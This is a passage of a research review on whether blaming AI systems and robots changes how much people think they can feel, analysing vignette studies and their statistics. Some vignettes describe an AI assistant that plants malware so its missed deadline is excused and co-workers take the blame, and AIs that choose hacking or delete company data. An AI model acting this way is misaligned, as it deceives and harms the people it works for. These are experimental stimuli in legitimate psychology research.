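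This conflicts with the Essex experiments less than it first appears to. Participants in those experiments knew which machine had hurt the worker and only had to decide whether it could be at fault, while participants in the game had to work out who had caused the loss. The link between experience and responsibility is also uncertain. With 48 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.57. In this sample, "morality" also grouped with the experience items, though the 2007 mind survey grouped it with agency. The experience score therefore partly measured whether the robot seemed to know right from wrong.

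### Does a worse outcome bring more blame?

*Guilty Artificial Minds*, by the two philosophers who devised the potato-field robot, tested an earlier version of the story on 513 participants. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. Then either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect on blame, accounting for 22 per cent of the variation, against 4 per cent for the kind of agent. Participants were almost as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human did. They could instead have said that it "had information", but they did not prefer this weaker phrase for the robot.

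Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, since people usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. They favor the explanation that once someone has been hurt, people look harder for a responsible human because they want someone to answer for the harm. After a near miss that search is less urgent, so people can blame the robot freely. Stuart and Kneer also suggest that people use blame to teach. After a near miss, blaming the robot might teach it to be more careful, but after real harm people would want to correct the human behind the robot.

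If either explanation is right, blame depends partly on who else is available to take it, as well as on the mind people see in the machine. But the evidence for the effect is weak. Each version of the story had only about 43 readers, and the drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Kneer and Stuart's 347-person study used nearly the same story and found no effect of outcome on blame. The published version of *Guilty Artificial Minds* also describes an experiment by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew as the harm grew.

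In Carro and Lagnado's hacking study, people blamed the AI more than its user, which seems to be the opposite result. The study cannot show how the outcome affects blame, because money is lost in every story. Its main comparison was also between an AI and a person in different roles. In further experiments with 159 and 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the crime and swapped the roles of AI and human.

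| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI (0–100) | Blame for the human (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek money and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

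An AI that chose the crime received a blame rating of 74, compared with 94 for a human who made the same choice. An AI that followed orders received 47, compared with 87 for a human who followed the same orders. *Guilty Artificial Minds* also found lower blame for the robot. Blame for the AI rose when it chose the criminal means, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. When Carro and Lagnado asked participants in their first study to explain their ratings, 26 per cent of the explanations concerned intent or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent a broken norm.

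### From imaginary robots to working agents

Many studies in the 2010s used imaginary machines in moral dilemmas. Participants judged a robot deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several, or a military drone deciding whether to launch a missile. According to the review in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were willing to blame an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. People blamed robots more than humans for refusing to divert the trolley, possibly because they do not credit a robot with the justifications they accept from a person. Dawtry and Callan object that real robot accidents seldom involve an explicit choice like this, and that observers often cannot tell whether a decision by the robot played any part.

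Joo collected responses in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants could have had a long conversation with an AI. In newer studies, participants judge a kind of system that many of them use. Researchers have also begun to include the people and companies around the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. When the researchers described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool that carried out the hacking, participants gave the tool 79 points for blame and the model 70. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although participants did not have to divide a fixed total.

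In Nguyen and colleagues' mock-juror study, participants gave the AI some fault in 40 per cent of judgments about a leaked manuscript and 37 per cent about deleted business data, but only 16 per cent about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. This fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that blame depends on whether the AI seems to act for itself, though the company's part in the harm also varied between the cases. Mock jurors who saw more agency in the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI in the story (a correlation of 0.12). This is a poor test, as it was for experience, and the two agency questions also did not measure the same thing very reliably.

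People may blame AI less often outside experiments than these figures suggest. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people about chatbots. Only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour when answering the opening questions, and they mostly complained that chatbots were inaccurate or intrusive. One participant said a chatbot that "sounded really confident" gave incomplete instructions for jump-starting a car, which is closer to a complaint about a faulty product than to moral blame. Vignette experiments ask people directly how much the AI is at fault, which may lead them to consider blaming it when they otherwise would not.

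### Agency carries the blame

Perceived agency best explains blame, especially the perceived ability to know what an action will do and choose it anyway. Knowledge had the largest effect in the fertiliser studies, and choosing the means had the largest effect in the hacking stories. People don't need to think something can feel in order to blame it, since Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed robots more than machines while seeing almost no capacity to feel in either.

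Joo's figures suggest that people may still blame an AI more when they see experience in it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that people may see slightly more experience in emotionally expressive chatbots, such as the companion app Replika, than in other AI systems. Researchers could test this by giving participants four versions of the same AI, combining high or low agency with high or low feeling, and checking that each description changed only the intended capacity. None of the experiments on blame described here did this.

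The number of people who blame AI is therefore a poor measure of how many think it can suffer. A person can blame an AI agent for deleting a company's files while thinking it has no more feeling than the computer it runs on. If blaming machines does lead people to see them as victims, it must do so by changing how much feeling people see in them afterward.

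## Does a machine that does wrong seem more able to feel, or less?

People tend to see less feeling in a robot that attacks someone than in one that tries to help. The closest tests so far have not found that doing wrong makes a machine seem more able to feel. Swiderska and Küster (2020) ran three of these tests in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, all on how people perceive a robot that harms an elderly man.

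They compared typecasting with dehumanisation, which means denying human mental qualities to a being, often one that has done wrong. They cite six experiments by Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza in which people credited cruel humans with less agency than kind or neutral ones and thought them less worthy of moral concern. The two theories disagree mainly about agency. A wrongdoer should seem better at planning and deciding under typecasting, but worse under dehumanisation. In the invented example of the care robot, dehumanisation might lower its score from 30 to 25 for agency and from 10 to 5 for experience. Under both theories, people should see less feeling in a robot they condemn, so neither would predict that it looks like a victim.

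### Robots that attack an old man

In one experiment, 125 people read about robots working as carers and then about an elderly man who trips while walking. His carer robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on seven capacities linked to agency, seven linked to experience and two linked to consciousness. They rated the attacking robot lower on agency, by a little under half a standard deviation, and lower on consciousness, but their experience ratings did not reliably differ between the two robots. Half of the stories also described the robot's inner states, which made no reliable difference either.

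Participants did not think the robot meant to attack. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated the attack at 2.86, hardly above the 2.40 for the failure to help. Many of them probably pictured a malfunction. The agency questions asked about controlling actions and understanding right from wrong, and a robot that malfunctions and hits an old man does seem bad at both. The low agency score may therefore be an ordinary conclusion from the robot's behaviour rather than dehumanisation.

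Swiderska and Küster then replaced the text with pictures. Each of 112 people saw a human-like robot next to an elderly man about to fall. The robot was attacking him with a club, stretching out its arms towards him, or not reacting. This time participants thought the attack was intentional (5.89). They rated the attacking robot 2.67 for experience, the helpful robot 3.39 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. Ratings of agency and consciousness did not reliably differ among the three robots, and a combined test of all three measures fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

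Participants saw the most feeling in the helpful robot. They saw slightly more in the attacking robot than in the one that did nothing, but the gap of 0.25 was well within what chance could produce. Swiderska and Küster point out that the helpful robot's face may have looked frightened for the man. Fear and emotions are two of the seven capacities in the experience score, so the expression alone could have raised the robot's score.

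The final experiment used animations, so it needed no weapon. The 129 participants watched either a robot or a human. In the malevolent version, the character kicked the old man in the back and he fell. In the benevolent version, it ran towards him as he started to fall and knelt beside him. Participants rated the kicker lower than the helper on agency, consciousness and experience, whether the character was a robot or a human. They thought the human could feel far more than the robot (5.32 against 2.91) but rated the two about the same on agency (4.50 and 4.35).

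The table compares the results for the two dimensions. The effect sizes, in standard deviations, are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Comparison | Agency of the wrongdoer | Experience of the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (125 people) | Attack or failure to help | Lower, by about 0.5 | No reliable difference |
| Pictures (112 people) | Attack or attempt to help | No reliable difference | Lower, by about 0.4 |
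| Pictures (112 people) | Attack or no reaction | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Animations, robot and human together (129 people) | Kick or attempt to help | Lower, by about 0.9 | Lower, by about 0.5 |

Swiderska and Küster conclude that people saw less mind in malevolent robots than in benevolent and neutral ones. For feeling, their data support only the comparison with benevolent robots. The animations compared an attacking robot with a helping one but had no neutral version, so they can't show whether cruelty lowered the rating or kindness raised it. The picture experiment suggests that the difference came mostly from kindness raising the rating.

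The samples are also too small to rule out modest changes in either direction. With about 37 people per picture, the attacking robot's true experience rating could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 points lower than the unresponsive robot's to 0.9 points higher. None of the experience questions were about pain, which matters most for deciding whether something can be a victim. However, the human-like robots in the pictures scored between 2.4 and 3.4 on a scale that starts at 1, so their ratings had more room to fall than those of most AI systems.

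The results count against typecasting more than against dehumanisation. Typecasting is supposed to apply to heroes as well as villains, so the helper in the animations should have seemed no more able to feel than the kicker, but participants saw it as more able to feel. One possible reply is that the helper's behaviour was not very heroic. It knelt beside a man who had already started to fall, and participants rated its behaviour 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neither right nor wrong.

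Swiderska and Küster's animation group also expected the old man to suffer more when the other character was human (6.09) than when it was a robot (5.68). The researchers suggest that harm seems less serious when a lesser mind causes it. But these averages combine the kicks with the attempts to help, and the researchers do not report whether the gap appeared in the kicks alone. If their suggestion is right, people may see both a robot that does harm and the man it injures as less of a victim, with the robot seeming less sensitive and the man seeming to suffer less.

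### One AI's wrong and concern for all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) measured how much people care about the way a machine is treated, which is different from whether they think it can feel. Unlike most of Swiderska and Küster's comparisons, its experiments include a machine that does nothing notable. In both studies, participants read about an assistant at an office with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its co-workers' work, and many of them are scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant downloads specialised software by the standard procedure and the day goes on as usual.

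In Study 1, 720 US participants read about either a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant. They then rated that assistant and its group, either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. Study 2 had 684 participants and called the assistant Ezal, a name that a pilot group had rated about halfway between human and machine. Participants read that Ezal was either a human or a "smart artificial assistant", and all of them rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The moral standing score was the average of ratings from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as that the assistant deserves respect.

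| Whom participants rated | Moral standing after sabotage | Moral standing after normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants in general | 3.45 | 3.82 |
| Study 1: human assistants in general | 5.53 | 5.89 |
| Study 2: Ezal, as an AI | 3.64 | 4.89 |
| Study 2: Ezal, as a human | 4.76 | 6.45 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 3.65 | 4.28 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 6.34 | 6.59 |

The table leaves out the individual assistants in Study 1 because their published averages seem to contain a copying error. The figures for the human assistant are identical to those for human assistants in general, and the chatbot's figures rise after sabotage although the text describes a fall. The accompanying test indicates that sabotage lowered concern for the chatbot and human together by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and that the drop was larger for the human.

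In Study 2, the AI Ezal lost 1.25 points after committing sabotage, and AIs in general lost about half as much (0.63), although only Ezal had done anything wrong. Manoli and colleagues call this spillover, and they also found it in Study 1, where chatbot assistants in general lost 0.37 points. They cite research by Longoni and colleagues on welfare programmes, in which reading about an algorithm's mistake made people more critical of other algorithms than reading about an official's mistake made them of other officials. These results weigh against the idea that publicity about AI wrongdoing will build sympathy for AI, since a reader who hears that one AI agent sabotaged an office may care a little less about how people treat a different one.

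The "double standard" in the paper's title is the claim that people generalise from one AI to all AIs but not from one human to all humans. In Study 2, the drop for humans in general was 0.25 points, which was not significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.47). That test pooled the spread in ratings of AIs and humans, and people disagreed much more about AIs. Measured against the spread in ratings of humans alone, which can be calculated from the published standard errors, the drop for humans was about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.45 for AIs. The contrast between AIs and humans is therefore weaker than it looks, but the finding that one AI's wrongdoing lowers concern for AIs in general still holds. Manoli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think of AIs as more alike than humans are.

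A lower score for moral standing does not necessarily mean people think a machine feels less. Someone can say a saboteur doesn't deserve respect and still object to anyone hurting it. People react similarly to other people. Manoli and colleagues cite four experiments by Yu and colleagues in which 421 participants had less sympathy for immoral people in need, even when the immoral behaviour had nothing to do with the need. Presumably few participants thought an immoral person in trouble felt nothing. The results could mean that wrongdoing lowers concern directly, without changing how much people think the wrongdoer can feel.

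### Capable machines get more concern

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In an online experiment about a robot that humans had treated morally or immorally, people who credited the robot with more moral agency also thought it deserved more moral concern, however the humans had behaved. Typecasting predicts that they would think it deserved less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites several studies in which people were more willing to protect machines that they thought could think, act and feel, but adds that the relationship is not always straightforward. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) also links the perception of mind in AI to both moral agency and moral consideration.

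Both sets of findings can be true, because one concerns differences between machines or between people, and the other concerns how a machine's moral standing changes when it does wrong. In Manoli and colleagues' second study, the AI Ezal and the human Ezal each lost just under a third of their standing, measured from the bottom of the scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate a simple chatbot's moral standing at 2.5 and a sophisticated one's at 5.5, on a scale that starts at 1. If both sabotage an office and lose a third of their standing above that minimum, the simple chatbot falls to 2.0 and the sophisticated one to 4.0. A survey would still find that people care more about the sophisticated chatbot, even though they care less about both than before.

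A positive correlation can also come from differences between people. Someone who readily sees minds in machines will tend to rate a robot highly for both agency and moral concern, whatever the robot does. So the correlation cannot show that a person would care more about a robot after holding it responsible for something.

These studies also use "agency" to mean different things. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, defines moral agency as the capacity to be good and do good. Swiderska and Küster asked about planning, memory and understanding others. Manoli and colleagues asked how likely the assistant was to do certain good and bad things, such as save someone in danger or break the law, which is closer to a judgment of character. After the sabotage, participants rated the AI Ezal as much more likely to act immorally (5.17 versus 2.38) and less likely to act morally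 (3.16 versus 4.71). A machine can therefore gain "agency" on one of these scales while losing it on another, so a finding that wrongdoing raised or lowered a robot's agency is unclear unless the researchers say what they measured.

These judgments do not reliably rise together. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* examined whether people's judgments of a humanoid robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness go together when they first meet it, and its title describes the connection as unstable. Banks also warns experimenters that earlier attempts to produce particular reactions by changing a robot's behaviour proved unreliable, because people's interpretation of the behaviour mattered more than the behaviour itself. Swiderska and Küster had this problem in their text experiment with the carer robot, where they described an intentional attack but readers saw an accident.

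If people judge machines as they judge humans, they might lose more concern for a wrongdoing AI the more human-like it is. The human Ezal lost more points than the AI Ezal, 1.69 against 1.25, though both lost about the same share of their standing. An experiment could test whether people take away a fixed share of whatever concern they had, or penalise a wrongdoer more harshly when they think it should have known better.

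### A machine that only makes pictures

Manoli and colleagues' neutral condition makes it unlikely that merely reading about a machine causes the loss of concern. A study of AI-generated art also suggests that people's views of a machine's mind do not shift easily. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) tested a philosophical idea that moral standing comes from relationships with others rather than from inner qualities, which would mean that engaging with a machine's creations might raise its standing. They used ten images that people could not reliably tell from human work.

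In one study, 140 people priced each image and rated the AI system that made them, in either order. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who rated the system after seeing its images gave it 0.42 for experience, and people who rated it beforehand gave it 0.25, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.13). Agency ratings did not reliably change. In a second study, 263 people rated the system either before seeing its images or after learning what others had supposedly thought each image was worth. Some of them saw prices three times higher or lower than the true ones. This study also measured moral standing directly, with statements such as that the system "deserves protection", and found no reliable difference between the groups. The only reliable difference in how people saw the system's mind was that those who saw inflated prices gave it less agency than those who rated it first (1.31 against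 1.86).

The study is best read as a null result that doesn't generalize far. Nobody in it did anything wrong, and pricing ten pictures involved people only weakly with the machine. People also thought the system could feel almost nothing to begin with, and the first study had enough participants to detect only medium-sized effects, so a small rise in perceived feeling could have gone unnoticed. The results do show that people can admire what a machine produces, and think that it can create art, without thinking that it feels much or deserves protection. Blame will probably have to affect people more strongly than pricing pictures did if it is to change how much feeling they see in a machine.

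### Doing wrong and being held to account

All of these studies of wrongdoing vary what the machine did, but none varies how anyone responds to it. Holding a wrongdoer to account is a separate act that other people carry out afterwards, for example by demanding an explanation, finding the wrongdoer at fault or imposing a penalty. A machine can do harm without anyone holding it to account, and people can hold it to account for harm that was really its owner's fault.

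In the office story, the chatbot assistant plants the malicious software, but the co-workers are scolded for it. Participants may have lost concern for the assistant partly because it escaped blame while innocent people took it. If the company's managers had publicly found the assistant at fault, participants might have lost less concern for it, or more. In Swiderska and Küster's study, the story of the robot and the old man ends with the attack, and nobody in it accuses the robot. Swiderska and Küster also asked participants how wrong and how intentional the robot's behaviour was, but not how much blame it deserved.

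Holding a machine accountable could have effects that its wrongdoing alone does not. When a tribunal finds an AI agent at fault for deleting a company's files, it treats the agent as something that could have acted differently. Readers who accept this may come to see more mind in the agent, as the general-mind account suggests, even though the deletion lowered their opinion of it. Others may think the company is using the agent as a scapegoat, which under dyadic completion would give them a reason to see it as a victim. The finding could also confirm readers' view of the agent as a villain and further lower their concern for it. An experiment that varies only whether the agent deleted the files on purpose would not show which of these happens.

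Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing this with their mock jurors, but every juror could first assign fault to the AI and then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault. Only at the end did jurors answer questions about whether AI can feel pain and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned the cases and, later, the rules for dividing compensation, but not whether the AI could be held at fault. Jurors who chose to blame the AI may therefore already have seen machines differently from the others. The data make a correlation above about 0.26 between blaming the AI and seeing feeling in AI unlikely. That is some evidence against a strong connection, but it leaves open whether an official finding of fault would change how people see the AI that receives it.

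No published experiment appears to assign accountability at random and then measure how much feeling people see in the machine. The evidence on this step is therefore indirect and comes from studies in which machines do wrong and from correlations between blame and perceived feeling.

Researchers could easily test directly whether blaming an AI changes how much people think it can feel. They could give everyone the same story, in which an AI agent deletes a company's data, and vary only the ending. In one version, an inquiry finds the AI at fault. In another, it finds the company at fault for deploying the AI carelessly, and in a third there is no inquiry. Participants would then rate that particular AI, rather than AI in general, on its capacity for pain, pleasure and fear, and on its agency. Adding a version in which nothing goes wrong would show how much the deletion itself affects the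 ratings.

A new study should ask about blame and feeling in random order, because asking about a machine's mind can evidently change later judgments. In Lima and colleagues' first study, people who answered the questions about mind before pricing the images valued them at about $2,150 on average, compared with about $3,240 for people who priced them first. The new study would also need a large sample. Manoli and colleagues calculated that a study needs 787 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, about six times as many as watched the animations of the robot and the old man.

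## Does a robot seem more able to feel when someone mistreats it?

People who read about someone deliberately hurting a robot rate it as slightly more able to feel pain than people who read about someone looking after it, though on average both groups still disagree that it can feel pain. Psychologists call this finding the harm-made mind. The robots in these studies have done nothing wrong, unlike the robot that kicked an old man or the assistant that sabotaged an office. The studies are the best evidence so far that people can come to see a machine as a victim, but they are about mistreatment rather than blame.

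In 2015 someone beheaded hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked as a social experiment, and left it in a Philadelphia park. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) recount in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* that many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. They may have pitied the robot, been angry at the vandal, or felt sorry for the people who built it. Experiments can separate these reactions by asking people what they think the robot can feel.

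### A patient, a robot, a corpse and an employee

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reports five experiments in which some participants read about a person deliberately harming someone or something, while others read about the same person behaving properly. Participants then rated the mind of the person or thing that had been harmed or treated properly.

One story was about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the version in which her nurse unplugs her food supply every night, hoping Ann will starve so the nurse can collect money promised by a relative in Ann's will. Although participants had read that Ann could not feel pain and would probably never recover, those who read about the starvation credited her with more mind than those who read about a competent nurse. In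 another experiment, participants also credited a corpse with more mind when a mortician violated it.

Participants read a story about George, described as a highly complex social robot that could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, his caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly re-oils his circuits. In the other, Dr Richardson envies George's creator and regularly stabs a scalpel into George's sensors. Participants who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of feeling pain and also gave him higher ratings for other mental capacities. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* that, across these experiments, the additional capacities people attributed included emotions, hunger, self-control and planning.

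Ward and colleagues explain this by dyadic completion. The wrongdoer is obvious but the target seems unable to suffer, so readers come to see the target as more able to suffer. They call this an intuitive cognitive error. As the theory predicts, unintentional harm did not have the same effect.

The fifth experiment gave the opposite result. Its victim was Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman whose boss physically abuses her. Sharon seemed less able to feel pain, and seemed to have less mind overall, to participants who read about the abuse than to those whose version left it out. Ward and colleagues concluded that mistreatment makes people see less mind in victims with a full mind and more in victims with little or no mind. They suggested looking for the threshold at which the effect reverses.

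The threshold may partly reflect the rating scale. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, note that Ann, George and the corpse may have started so near the bottom of the scale, and Sharon so near the top, that their ratings could move easily in only one direction. If a story about abuse only made people's answers more varied, the scale would cut off the low answers for George and the high ones for Sharon. George's average would then rise and Sharon's would fall, even if the story had no general tendency to make people see more or less mind in a victim. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about a rule based on a single experiment with a conscious victim.

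### Burned faces

The psychologists Swiderska and Küster, who also studied malevolent robots, have tested the harm-made mind with avatars, which are computer-generated figures. In *Avatars in Pain* (2018), they showed people images of robotic and human-like avatars, some with a facial wound. Participants attributed more mind to the wounded avatars of both kinds, even though the wounds did not appear deliberate.

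In the 2020 study, 253 people each saw one of eight pictures. Each picture showed a hand pointing a taser or a flower at a robotic or human avatar, with or without a burn on its face. Every avatar had the same neutral expression. Participants rated the avatar from 1 to 7 on pain and on nine other capacities, including fear, pleasure and consciousness, which the researchers averaged into a score for mind.

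The burn raised the mind score by about a third of a standard deviation across all the avatars. The taser made no reliable difference compared with the flower (p = 0.11). Compared with the average for the taser and flower pictures, the burn raised the robot's pain rating from 2.06 to 2.61, but its mind score only from 2.13 to 2.35. The human avatar's mind score rose more than three times as much, from 4.12 to 4.90. This difference between the robot and the human could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the evidence that a burn makes a robot seem to have more mind is still weaker than the overall result suggests.

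These results conflict with Ward and colleagues' account in two ways. Intent made no difference to perceived mind, and participants saw more mind in the human avatars when they were hurt, whereas Sharon was seen as having less. The second may not be a real conflict, because participants rated even the unharmed human avatar's mind at about 4 out of 7 and probably did not see it as a person with a full mind. The result for intent is harder to dismiss. A burn may look painful whoever caused it, so participants may not have needed to infer a victim from a wrong. Readers of a story about a scalpel in a sensor cannot see the injury, so they may depend more on what Dr Richardson meant to do.

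Intent did affect dehumanisation scores in the 2020 study, which were higher when the hand held a taser. Küster and Swiderska see this as support for the view that cruelty dehumanises its target. However, some of the questions were about whether the avatar was an object or a means to an end, and participants may have answered by describing how the person with the taser was treating it.

### Stabbing George again

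Wieringa and colleagues ran the largest tests of the harm-made mind in robots, repeating the George experiment with 429 and then 677 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for both experiments so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They suspected that the original effect was large partly because the story gave George emotional abilities, so they wrote a second description in which George was just as complex but could neither detect nor show emotions. Each participant read one of the two descriptions, followed by either the stabbing or the re-oiling.

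The first experiment used the original wording of the stabbing, in which Dr Richardson envies George's creator and so may really be trying to hurt the creator. The researchers changed the story for the second experiment to make it clearer that George was the target. Dr Richardson became George's creator, bored with keeping the robot running, and the story stated that he knew he was harming it.

Participants rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") whether George could feel pain. They then rated him on 18 other capacities, and the researchers averaged those 18 ratings into a score for overall mind.

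| Experiment and robot | Pain, re-oiled | Pain, stabbed | Mind, re-oiled | Mind, stabbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, George shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 3.82 | 3.76 |
| First, George has no emotions | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Second, George shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
| Second, George has no emotions | 1.34 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

The stabbing raised the pain rating in all four comparisons, and the overall effect was significant in both experiments. But it was small, about 0.24 standard deviations in the first and 0.29 in the second (converted from the published test statistics), compared with 0.38 for the smallest effect that Ward and colleagues reported. Every average stayed well below 4, the middle of the scale, and ratings rose mainly because fewer people chose "strongly disagree". It is more accurate to say that the stabbing made some people less sure that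 George felt nothing than that it made them believe he was in pain.

How George was described mattered more than how he was treated. Describing him as having emotional abilities raised the pain rating by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. A company that gives its chatbot an emotional manner may therefore do more to make it seem able to suffer than a user who abuses it.

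Wieringa and colleagues expected the stabbing to have a larger effect on the emotional George. The rise in pain was somewhat larger for him in both experiments, but not significantly so, and a statistical comparison favoured a model with no difference by about ten to one in the first experiment and four to one in the second. The researchers cite other studies in which a robot's features did matter, including one in which people saw more mind in a mistreated robot if its face could move expressively. Written descriptions may be a weak way to convey emotion.

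The stories also have a small flaw. The cruel version mentions George's sensors, while the kind version mentions his circuits. Readers may think of a sensor as something that feels, so the word itself could have contributed to a rise of a few tenths of a point.

### Why overall mind did not rise

Ward and colleagues found that harming George led people to attribute more mind to him overall. Wieringa and colleagues did not find this, although stabbing him raised his pain rating, and people who thought he could feel more pain also rated his other mental capacities higher. Wieringa's team used mediation analysis to explain this pattern.

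In the first experiment, the stabbing raised the pain rating by about 0.3 points, and each point of pain went with a little over 0.4 points of overall mind, which gives an indirect effect through pain of 0.13. The direct effect is the difference that remains between people who gave George the same pain rating but read different stories. Those who had read about the stabbing gave him 0.18 points less for overall mind. The total effect is the sum of the two:

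- First experiment: 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05
- Second experiment: 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01

Neither total effect differs reliably from zero. Two effects of opposite sign offset each other, which statisticians call suppression. The negative effect was reliable for experience but not for agency. On this basis, Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it.

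*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* reports a similar pattern in how much people like a robot. Grundke, Stein and Appel showed participants a robot in a harmful situation. Participants felt more empathy for it, and those who felt more empathy liked it more. But when the researchers controlled for empathy, the harmful situation made people like the robot less.

### Explaining the negative half

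Wieringa and colleagues offer three explanations for the negative effect. The first is that people justify harm by denying that its victim has a mind, just as many meat eaters deny that the animals they eat have one. This fits poorly with participants' judgments of Dr Richardson. They rated the stabbing 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, on a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"), so it is unclear why they would want to justify it.

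The second explanation is that a stabbed robot at first seems to hurt, and people then remind themselves that it is only a robot. People perceive fewer victims in apparently harmless wrongs when they have time to think, and Wieringa's participants could take as long as they liked. Viewers interviewed in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) also showed this kind of conflict after watching a video in which people damaged a spider-like robot's legs. One thought that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Another knew that it had no feelings, but said "it made me feel a bit sad for some reason". Viewers of a two-legged robot were less conflicted, and one "imagined a small child being bullied".

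Wieringa and colleagues suggest testing this two-stage account with a dual-process experiment that either suppresses or encourages reflection. Participants might have to answer within a few seconds or explain their reasoning before they answer. If the account is right, the stabbing should raise George's pain rating most in people who have to hurry, and the negative effect should appear mainly in people with time to think. However, the account doesn't easily explain why the pain rating stayed up, since someone who reflects that George is only a robot should lower that rating as well as his ratings for fear and pleasure.

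Behaviour may be a better measure of the quick response than ratings are. For her doctoral research, Marieke Wieringa asked people to choose between doing a boring task and shaking a robot. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. They may have thought the robot was in distress, or they may just have disliked the noise. Wieringa also reports that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that imitates distress.

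The third explanation is that robots that recognise and react to emotions make some people uneasy, and they may cope by denying that such a robot has a mind. If so, the stabbing should lower the emotional George's mind rating more than the unemotional George's. In the second experiment, it lowered the emotional George's overall rating by 0.19 points and raised the unemotional George's by 0.17, which would also fit Ward and colleagues' idea of a threshold. But the first experiment showed almost no change for either robot, so the difference in the second may well be due to chance.

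A fourth possibility is that nobody dehumanised George. People differ in how readily they see minds in machines, and this alone can produce a negative direct effect. In an invented example, sceptics give a re-oiled robot 1 for pain and 2 for everything else, while believers give it 3 for pain and 4 for everything else. If reading about a stabbing adds one point to everyone's pain rating and changes nothing else, sceptics give 2 for both pain and the rest, and believers give 4 for both.

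In this example, each extra point of pain goes with one extra point of mind, so the estimated indirect effect is +1. But among people who give the same pain rating, those who read about the stabbing rate the robot one point lower on everything else, because the story raised their pain rating to one that only more generous people would otherwise give. The estimated direct effect is therefore −1. The total effect is zero, and the direct effect is negative even though the story didn't make any reader rate the robot lower.

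Wieringa and colleagues' totals, −0.05 and −0.01, are very close to what this would produce. It would also explain why the negative effect was clearer for experience, which is more closely tied to pain than agency is. Their data cannot rule out genuine dehumanisation, since a real loss and a real gain could also cancel out. But the simplest reading is that the stabbing made George seem slightly more able to feel pain without changing how people saw the rest of his mind, including his capacity to feel afraid or want things. For most people, that would make him a victim only in a limited sense.

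### Repairing a housework robot

If people attribute a mind to a robot to complete a moral act, helping it should have a similar effect to mistreating it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested this in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, with 129 Japanese participants, half of them aged 20 or younger. The participants read about HK-12, a humanlike robot that cleans, does the washing and plays with the children in a relative's home. One day it breaks down and waves its arms meaninglessly. In two versions of the story, "you" either repair it with a screwdriver or just move it to the next room. In the other two, the relative does one or the other while you watch.

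Tanibe and colleagues expected that helping the robot would raise its perceived capacity for pleasure, the counterpart of pain. It did so only for participants who imagined doing the repair themselves (p = 0.004). When the relative repaired HK-12, participants saw no more capacity for pleasure in it than when the relative moved it (p = 0.87). The effect on experience as a whole was weaker and was not significant even for those who imagined doing the repair (p = 0.09).

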